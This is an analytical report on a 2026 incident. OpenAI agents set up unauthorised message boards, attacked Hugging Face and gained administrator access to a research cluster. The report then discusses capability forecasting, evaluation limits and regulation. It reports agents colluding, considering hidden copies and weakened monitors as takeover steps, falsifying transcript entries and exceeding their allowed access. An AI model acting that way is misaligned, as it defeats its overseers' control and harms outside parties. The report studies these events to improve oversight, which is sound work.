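Platformer quotes Cotra as saying that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She has in mind a takeover that starts inside an AI company, in which agents keep hidden copies of themselves running on the company's computers, recruit newer models and weaken the systems that monitor them. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step, keeping hidden copies running, within six months. That estimate does not cover the takeover itself, so one reader's objection that few ways of seizing power by force would be available by then does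 not apply to it.

Her percentage is an impression, since nobody has a scale from ordinary cheating to a takeover. Another reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to pass a test and that messages and deception helped them. The records partly support this. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about fooling the scorer and other automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people.

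Patel also raised with Cotra the objection that such accounts treat the agents too much like people. Words such as "sacrifice" and "collective" come from the agents' own messages, but models learn to write from human text, so they may use those words without having the feelings a person would.

OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot", but notes that the agents were running without the safeguards it applies to its public products. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. This result is reassuring about ChatGPT but less relevant to Cotra's scenario, which concerns the agents a company runs internally, because OpenAI's internal agents were the ones running without the safeguards.

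Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that AI systems coordinate both better and much faster than people. The July records are good evidence of speed but weaker evidence of quality, because nobody gave 1,200 people the same problem for comparison. The agents also allowed only 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, which few human organisations would do.

### Detailed records of a single incident

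The records are unusually complete for an unplanned event. Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in those transcripts.

Less complete records would have given a different picture. On their second visit to OpenAI, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that at that point they could not tell whether the agents' holds and vetoes had any effect or were a kind of play-acting. They did not work out what the large projects were, or who had contributed to them, until the third visit.

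It is hard to say how often agents would coordinate like this in other settings. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible, and many of OpenAI's agents had enough computation to keep trying for days. OpenAI had also trained models to work together on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. Agents working on solvable tasks, with less time and no such training, might never have looked for one another.

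The message boards are better established than the attack, because agents created several of them between May and July. But these were not independent events, because OpenAI had trained the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved while an earlier board was in use, and the model may have learned the habit there. Patel also points out that this case came to light because the agents attacked an outside company. A similar group that stayed inside its developer's network might have gone unnoticed, so the lack of other known cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

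The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential details from their report. They say that, apart from the omissions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. More seriously, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and agents running that model had taken part in the incident. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have made the agents' work seem more impressive and better coordinated than it was, which would directly affect the case for group capability. They also can't rule out that it deliberately misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified, although the ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

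The outside investigation covered events only up to 13 July. Over the next six days, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and the public has only the company's account of that period. Patel notes that the published evidence does not rule out that the agents left hidden copies running there, though he doubts they did.

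## Forecasts and tests, and what they missed

OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure what single agents could do. In most tests of AI systems, one agent attempts a task and an evaluator scores the result. Forecasters later extrapolate from the scores. Such a test can understate what a large population of copies will do, even if the copies never communicate, because the population makes far more attempts than the test includes.

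### Rare successes in small tests

Suppose that a model can break into a certain well-defended program in 1 per cent of its attempts. An evaluator who gives it ten attempts will see ten failures about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and will probably conclude that it can't do the task. Someone who runs 500 copies of the same model will see at least one success more than 99 per cent of the time. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent,

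chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Attempts | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% |

The last row is the number of agents Anthropic was running at once in August. An evaluator needs about 3/p attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That is 300 attempts for an ability that works one time in 100, and 30,000 for one that works one time in 10,000. A test that could rule out rare successes would therefore have to be about as large as the population whose behaviour it was meant to predict.

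Actual tests are much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task. A model that succeeds at a task 31 per cent of the time will still fail all eight attempts in about one test out of 20. This has little effect on METR's averages, which combine many tasks, but eight failures are weak evidence that a model will never succeed at a particular task.

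More attempts help only if someone can recognise the success. In 500 attempts at a success rate of 1 per cent, about five succeed and 495 fail. If a checker accepts the five good results and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the failures, about 25 more, only one in six accepted results is good. An attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, but a drug company with 500 proposed molecules might need years of trials to find a good one.

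For extra copies to help, their errors must also not all coincide. A model that scores 1 per cent on a set of tasks may succeed once in a hundred attempts at every task, in which case more copies help greatly. Or it may always solve one task in a hundred and never solve the rest, in which case 500 copies solve no more than one does. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, because copies share the blind spots of their common training. If half the tasks are impossible for the model and it succeeds at the others 2 per cent of the time, the average is still 1 per cent, and 500 copies will solve about half of the tasks.

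### Sudden gains on long tasks

A small gain in reliability can also look like a new ability. If a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete the task 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will complete the task 90 per cent of the time.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
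| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An evaluator who used only ten-step tasks would see the score rise from 90 to 99 per cent as the agent improved from the second row to the third, and might think the agent had nearly stopped improving. On 1,000-step tasks, the same improvement raises the success rate from almost zero to more than a third. The longest task that the agent completes half the time grows from 69 steps to 693.

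Learning to repair mistakes can cause the same kind of jump. If an agent errs in 1 per cent of its steps and learns to fix nine out of ten of those errors, it moves from the second row of the table to the third.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

The same arithmetic explains much of an earlier dispute about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing, while models above a certain size did much better. They called these abilities emergent. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that such abilities are hard to predict because performance looks the same at every smaller scale, leaving forecasters no trend to extrapolate.

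Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Most appeared under scoring rules that gave no credit for a partly correct answer. For example, if larger and larger models get each digit of a five-digit answer right 50, 80, 90 and 99 per cent of the time, they get the whole answer right 3, 33, 59 and 95 per cent of the time. Gradual progress on each digit therefore looks like a jump when only whole answers count. When Schaeffer and his colleagues scored the same answers by how close they were to correct, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

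This made the jumps less mysterious, but it only partly solved the forecasting problem. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the abrupt curve is the one that matters to users. To forecast from the smooth curve, a forecaster must first choose the task, find a measure that gives partial credit, and work out how high a model must score on it to complete the whole task.

### Predicting abilities in advance

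Researchers have since tried to predict such jumps directly. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found that training small models on a task makes the jump appear at a smaller model size. This let them predict the jump for models trained with up to four times as much compute. But a new generation of models may use far more than four times the compute of the last one, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

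Forecasters can also predict less from training compute than they used to. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that developers can greatly change a model's abilities with further training after the main run, so models made with similar amounts of compute vary widely. It therefore estimates the upper edge of what models reach at each level of compute, rather than a single score. This is sensible for safety, where the best result matters more than the typical one, but the estimate reflects only what developers have already achieved.

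The most precise forecasts come from looking inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and tracked when each learned induction, the ability to recognise that a sequence from earlier in the text is repeating and continue it. A simpler component, which looks back at the previous word, forms first. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). It typically gave 975 steps' warning, about 15 per cent of the training run.

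Howe then tried to make the method fail. He built an artificial language in which looking back at the previous word was useful for a reason other than induction, and prevented ten models from learning induction. The simpler component still formed in all ten, so the method gave a false alarm each time. A stricter rule, which required several parts of the mechanism together, gave none. But this rule works only for an ability that someone has already named and whose inner workings researchers understand, and Howe tested it only on small models. No researcher has identified, for example, a component that forms before agents learn to organise a message board.

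### One model, two scores

After building a model, its developer still has to bring out what it can do, which researchers call elicitation. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much difference elicitation can make. In it, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzle games that Park and colleagues gave to teams, tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model writes between turns. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long sessions. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did before each answer.

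| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The first run cost about $23,000 and the second about $26,000. An evaluator with only the Standard harness might have spent more on reasoning and still missed most of the improvement.

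The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. The official harness had discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. Once Sol could keep its reasoning and condense its history, it completed all six levels. According to MINT Research, the two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output tokens sixfold.

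Such scores are easy to misuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large increase.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, objects to harnesses built around a particular test but accepts general settings that any customer can use. This rule is reasonable for ranking models, but an evaluator judging what a model might do in the world also needs the best score anyone can get, because users will look for better settings too. The same is true of groups of agents, as Cursor found when it reorganised its own.

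### How a well-known measure reached its limit

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time human experts need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks and had models attempt the same ones. The paper reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

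METR fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. To locate h, METR needs tasks that the model often fails.

Such tasks ran out as models improved. METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more. Suppose that k is 1 and that all 31 take exactly eight hours. A model with a horizon of 100 hours would complete 93 per cent of them, and one with a horizon of 200 hours would complete 96 per cent. The difference is about one task, which is far too small to distinguish the two models.

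Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this limit in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little data for setting an upper bound. METR has since said that measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable.

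The human times are uncertain too. In March 2026 METR estimated that correcting for this might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. A horizon also applies to only one kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks.

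Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the measure is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace workers. He quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, few penalize mistakes, and none involve other agents. The last difference matters most for large populations of copies, because even a perfectly measured horizon would describe an agent working alone.

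METR responded to some of these problems in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

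METR has also tried measuring AI ability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which an AI agent achieves more per dollar than a person. On a project to train a small language model as fast as possible, people needed roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, to speed up training by 1 per cent. The six models METR tested had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. Such a measure has no fixed hardest task for models to exceed, but METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

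### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Forecasters have often underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the experts put it at 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests, so the evidence against their forecasts is not limited to one unlikely event. In 2026 the institute reported that recent test results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

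Trend lines have also underestimated progress. The UK AI Security Institute tracks the length of the cyberattack tasks that models can complete. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it found that the newest models had exceeded the trend set by earlier ones.

METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before also surprised unusually well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July incident, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

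*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast to err in the other direction. In it, AI companies automate their own research and produce superhuman systems before the end of 2027. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Mowshowitz, however, considers METR's finding about Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Both may be right, since they cover different periods and measures. Development may have started more slowly than the scenario and then caught up in research speed.

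*AI 2027* was right about the direction but wrong about the pace. In a study described by MINT Research, forecasters rightly thought failure was likely but were mostly wrong about the reason. Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days, and thousands of dollars in computation, to answer the questions behind two unpublished research papers. Before the runs, 12 members of the team made predictions, with a median forecast of a 30 per cent chance that a paper would be good enough to accept. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. Nine of the 11 forecasters who answered a question about engineering errors had expected the agents to get stuck in loops of errors they couldn't resolve. No such loops occurred, and the agents did all the engineering. They failed because they were poor at judging what made a result worth publishing.

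### What 272 experts expected

Forecasters have no test scores to extrapolate for the behaviour of groups of AI systems, so they mostly have to rely on opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. They asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. One of these, "multi-agent risks", includes conflict, collusion and failures that spread from agent to agent. The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks.

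The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average estimate was at least 5 per cent for every risk, including multi-agent risks, even if governments and companies took practical and affordable precautions. Some experts thought groups of agents mainly make other risks worse. One wrote that if 100 or 200 agents on different continents were working together, "no one would know what was going on".

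These percentages are beliefs, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues also note that forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, although those tournaments counted an event as a catastrophe only if it caused around 800 million deaths. Agreement between experts may partly come from persuasion. One participant changed their rating of education from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to multi-agent risks after reading the others' comments, and while this may be a sensible correction, it adds no new evidence.

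The written reasons are more informative than the percentages. Months before the Hugging Face attack, one expert warned of many agents whose coordination, division of labour and speed would be more than humans could oversee. That is a fair general description of what happened in July, but the expert expected it once AI had reached the human level or beyond, and OpenAI's agents did it earlier. Even with general warnings of this kind, Cotra was surprised by five things about how and why the agents cooperated.

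### Trends, particular abilities and groups

Aggregate trends have been the most predictable of these quantities, although forecasters have misjudged their speed. GPT-6 Astra appeared about 17 months after o3, which had a time horizon of 110 minutes. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from o3 gives a horizon of about 10 hours for Astra, while a four-month doubling time gives about 35 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Astra can finish tasks of about a working week. If that is correct, someone who expected exponential growth in 2025 was right about the shape of the curve but could easily have underestimated Astra's horizon by a factor of four. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

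Particular abilities have been much harder to foresee, even for people who designed tests of them. When ARC Prize released its games in March 2026, leading models scored about half a per cent. The foundation expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people to solve them. In the Provider Adapter, Astra later used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

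Groups of agents add further uncertainty. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that collusion and spreading failures cannot be predicted from safety tests of single agents. This is slightly too strong given De Marzo and colleagues' formula, although that formula covered only one simple choice with fixed rules. Reid and colleagues describe work by Riedl in which agents prompted to think about what the others might do formed organised groups with stable roles that nobody had assigned. They also warn that specialised agents could jointly acquire a dangerous ability even if none of them crosses a danger threshold alone.

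Small changes to the prompts may also affect whether agents collude, but the evidence is limited. In the simulated market of Huang and colleagues, collusion appeared once with the basic prompts, three times with prompts that gave the sellers a long-term outlook, and in none of five runs with prompts that included advice on strategy. If agents colluded in 20 per cent of runs whatever the prompt, a set of five runs would show no collusion about a third of the time. A developer would need dozens of runs to learn whether the advice made a difference.

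Even for λ, the simplest summary of how a group's output grows with its size, researchers have only a rough estimate from small groups. METR could draw its trend because it gave comparable tasks to successive generations of models. Experiments on groups have each used different tasks, rules and team sizes, so forecasters cannot yet combine the results into a trend and extend it.

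## What regulators and developers can do about capabilities they cannot foresee

Developers started running large groups of agents without a reliable forecast of what those groups can do. Regulators and developers therefore have to decide what to measure, when to allow more copies, what companies must report and how to prepare for surprises without a list of the abilities to look for.

### Laws that count training compute

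The main laws on advanced AI apply only to models trained with a great deal of computation. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce "systemic risks", the risks that the most capable models pose to society as a whole. California's law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

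Training compute is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and it does not depend on anyone's choice of test. But it also does not depend on how many copies the developer runs. At Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second, running one copy for a year takes computation equal to 0.03 per cent of the EU threshold. Running 10,000 copies takes about three times the threshold, but none of that computation counts towards it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing rules of this kind and finds that none attaches a duty to inference.

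In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argues that inference undermines these thresholds, because a model can make up for less training by computing for longer on each task. His rule of thumb amounts to

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

so ten times as much inference is worth about five times as much training. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, the rule gives:

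| Increase in inference compute | Equivalent training compute | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 10-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 100-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1,000-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

In every row, the model's actual training compute stays below both thresholds. The rule has limits because many ways of using extra inference stop helping after a point. But Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 had already used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

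Computation improves performance less when it is split among many agents than when one agent uses it all. Under Ord's later estimate of λ, 10,000 agents are equivalent to one agent using about 100 to 630 times as much inference. By the rule of thumb, they would perform like a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That range is above the EU threshold, and its upper end is just below California's. This calculation combines two rough estimates and extends one of them far beyond the small groups it came from, so it only suggests how large the gap might be.

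Besides using extra inference, developers can get around a threshold in other ways, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing models (Pistillo and Villalobos, cited in *Beyond Training*). *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that a small model can also gain much of a larger one's performance by learning from its outputs, and that companies do not always track how much computation they used. The paper calls it prudent to include inference in any measure of performance.

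Nobody can tell by examining a model how much inference compute it will use. Ord observes that current thresholds single out dangerous objects, while one that included inference would depend on how each person used the model. A developer that has just finished training a model does not know whether a customer will run it for a minute or a month. Ord considers adding a lower threshold for models trained to make good use of inference, but expects it to be more complicated and less clear-cut. *Beyond Training* would keep training compute as a first filter. This seems a reasonable way to decide which developers have duties, as long as the duties themselves depend on how those developers run their models.

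EU law also allows the Commission to designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and its access to tools among the criteria, and the Commission's guidance on agents adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Scalability is the closest criterion in this part of the law to the number of copies. However, the Commission has to decide on each model separately, while a company with enough chips can go from 100 copies to 10,000 in an afternoon.

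### Groups of agents in the EU Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable models can show they comply with the AI Act by following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

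The Code gives no maximum number of instances and no group size at which extra tests begin. It deals with groups indirectly, and leaves the important quantities to the developer:

| Subject | What developers agree to do | What they decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | Consider running in parallel, interactions with other AI systems, and "colluding" | How much weight to give each |
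| Tests between full assessments | Run lighter tests at trigger points, which may depend on inference compute | Where the trigger points lie |
| Realistic tests | Match the software and tools that they expect users to have | Whether this means a group, and how large |
| Unexpected abilities | Include open-ended testing, without a fixed list of tasks | How many agents take part |
| Changes after release | Update their report if a large increase in inference compute undermines it | How large an increase matters |

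The third row could already require group tests, because testing one agent does not match the expected use if a developer expects customers to run 1,000 agents together. Under the Code, developers should also give their evaluators enough computation for long and parallel runs, and 20 working days is an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. But a developer that tested five agents could still claim to have followed the Code, because nothing defines how closely a test must match the expected use.

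Models that a company uses only internally may escape the closest scrutiny, because the only fixed occasion for a full assessment is before release. Until then, developers run lighter tests and use the results to decide whether to do more. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. California does more to oversee internal use. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

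### Testing a group at its full size

Regulators and developers have good reason to test a group at the size it will have when deployed. The experiments with Qwen and Opus 5.5 teams suggest that results from smaller teams can be misleading. Small tests also usually miss rare events.

Testing large groups of agents is expensive, and OpenAI's run with 10,000 agents cost millions of dollars. Starting with smaller tests adds little to the bill. If a developer tests groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents for the same length of time, the first three tests together add about 11 per cent to the cost of the last. They may also reveal a problem early enough to make the last test unnecessary. A developer that intends to run 10,000 agents anyway can treat their first days of real work as the final test, as long as it watches the agents closely and is prepared to stop them.

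A more serious objection is that a test large enough to reveal a dangerous ability may also be large enough to cause the harm. This happened in July, when OpenAI ran its test with reduced safeguards to find out what the models could do. A full-size test of a group of models therefore needs at least as much protection as normal use. It also needs people who can stop it and know that they are allowed to.

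Developers can test only the groups of agents they control. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, and open environments such as the public internet, where no one is in charge. An organisation has fewer controls of its own in the second kind than in the first, and fewest in the third. If a bank's agents deal with those of a thousand customers, neither the bank nor the model's developer can run that combination in advance, because neither has all the agents. They would need a shared test environment, which somebody would have to build and pay for, or they would have to learn from the first real interactions.

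### Writing an "if" for an ability nobody has named

Developers commonly use if-then commitments to decide when to continue. The developer promises to put certain safeguards in place before going further if a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, if a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, the company might agree not to release it without strong protection against misuse.

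Under the EU Code, developers divide each risk into tiers, which they must define by measurable abilities of the model. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. Developers describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when their models will reach the next tier. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes such as tests that miss some of a model's abilities. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework that includes their own capability thresholds for catastrophic risks.

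Before a developer can commit to adding safeguards when a model reaches a certain ability, someone has to describe the ability, design a test for it and decide what result counts as reaching it. The Code names four risks that every developer must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, and may use other criteria where tiers don't suit. But no company could have promised in 2025 to add safeguards once its agents learned to send assignments through a package server, because nobody had thought of that ability. A safety margin does not solve this problem, because it has to be added to a measurement, and nobody can measure an ability they haven't thought of.

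One option is to base the "if" in an if-then commitment on conditions that tend to accompany unexpected abilities. Developers know these conditions before they start a run, so they don't have to guess what the agents will do.

| Proxy | Why it may help | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of instances | More instances make more attempts and can divide work | Ten fast copies may do more than 1,000 slow ones |
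| Total inference compute | It combines the number, speed and running time of the copies | A more efficient model does more with the same computation |
| Access to outside systems | Agents can do less damage where they have less access | Agents may gain access that nobody gave them |

All three measures are imperfect because they track opportunity rather than ability. Fifty copies with access to a power company's controls may be more dangerous than a million that each answer one customer's letter. A sensible rule would combine the measures and require extra checks when many instances can communicate with one another and access something important.

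The count should also include every instance that could join the group, regardless of its instructions. In ExploitGym, a count of OpenAI's official teams would have given a group size of one, even though all the agents could write to the same server.

The number of instances matters for another reason, which does not depend on any particular ability. It determines how much the agents can do before a person intervenes:

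work done before anyone intervenes = number of agents × response time

After the July attack, OpenAI introduced automated alerts about its agents' behaviour. When an alert is in the most severe category, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In that time, 100 agents do 50 hours of work, a little more than one person's working week, while 30,000 agents do 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of one person's work. To limit 30,000 agents to 50 hours of work, someone would have to stop them in six seconds. No person can do that reliably, which is a good reason for OpenAI's stated aim of shutting agents down automatically when problems are severe. A developer could also use this calculation to limit the number of copies it runs, allowing more only once it can stop them faster.

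### OpenAI's pause and the rules that followed

OpenAI's response to the attack shows how a developer can act without having set a condition for action in advance. It isolated the weights of the model most responsible and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. The company's later post *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the pause lasted two weeks and that the largest run restarted on 28 August.

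One problem with relying on such pauses is that OpenAI alone decided when this one should start and end. It said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding, but it did not specify any result that would have required it to wait longer, so an outsider could not have judged on 28 August whether the company had met its own standard. Still, the pause was more than a gesture because, by OpenAI's account, it was costly.

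OpenAI's permanent rules are more like the proxies. The company now requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. These rules depend on a model's capability and its access to tools, so they apply even to behaviour that nobody has predicted.

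OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the same attack, so they may do worse on a new kind of behaviour. The monitors also depend on agents continuing to write down their reasoning in a form that people or other models can understand.

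Outside evaluators could make such decisions easier to trust. The EU Code requires developers to use independent evaluators before release, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. After release, evaluators must have free access to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not take action against them for publishing what they find, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days.

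These evaluators examine a finished model. An embedded evaluator would work inside the company and see its internal runs as they happen. Wijk and colleagues arrived at OpenAI only after the July attack, whereas someone already inside might have asked about the message board in May. But embedded evaluators depend on their host for access and may hesitate to criticise it. The Code's definition of independence rules out financial, operational and management dependence on the company, so an embedded evaluator would need pay and access that the company could not withdraw.

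### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Incident-reporting laws do not require anyone to foresee an ability, because they apply after something has gone wrong. The EU Code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyberattack, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California allows 15 days. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to MultiState's 2025 comparison of the two states' bills, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

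These periods begin when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. If all three rules had applied to it, the deadlines for a first report would have been:

| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU Code, for a serious cyberattack | 5 days | 25 July |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August |

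Reporting rules like these help to prevent later incidents, but they are far too slow to limit one that is under way. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, and a report to the authorities that day would have met every deadline, although the attack had been over for a week. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. At that rate, even a two-day deadline would leave time for about 14,000 more actions.

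Earlier warnings are more useful, but reporting rules are more likely to miss them. An OpenAI team had seen the message board in late May, when it had harmed nobody outside the company. The Code can require a developer to reassess the risk and update its report on the model after a near miss, but it sets no deadline for reporting the near miss itself. California's quarterly assessments could include such signs, but only ten weeks passed between the first message on 12 May and OpenAI's announcement, so the whole episode could have fallen between two assessments.

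The public may learn less than the regulator, because the Code's incident reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes how other AI executives demanded more information about the attack in July, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. The company published it 36 days after its first announcement. That is fairly quick for a complicated investigation, but other developers were running similar agents in the meantime and had to guess what to look for.

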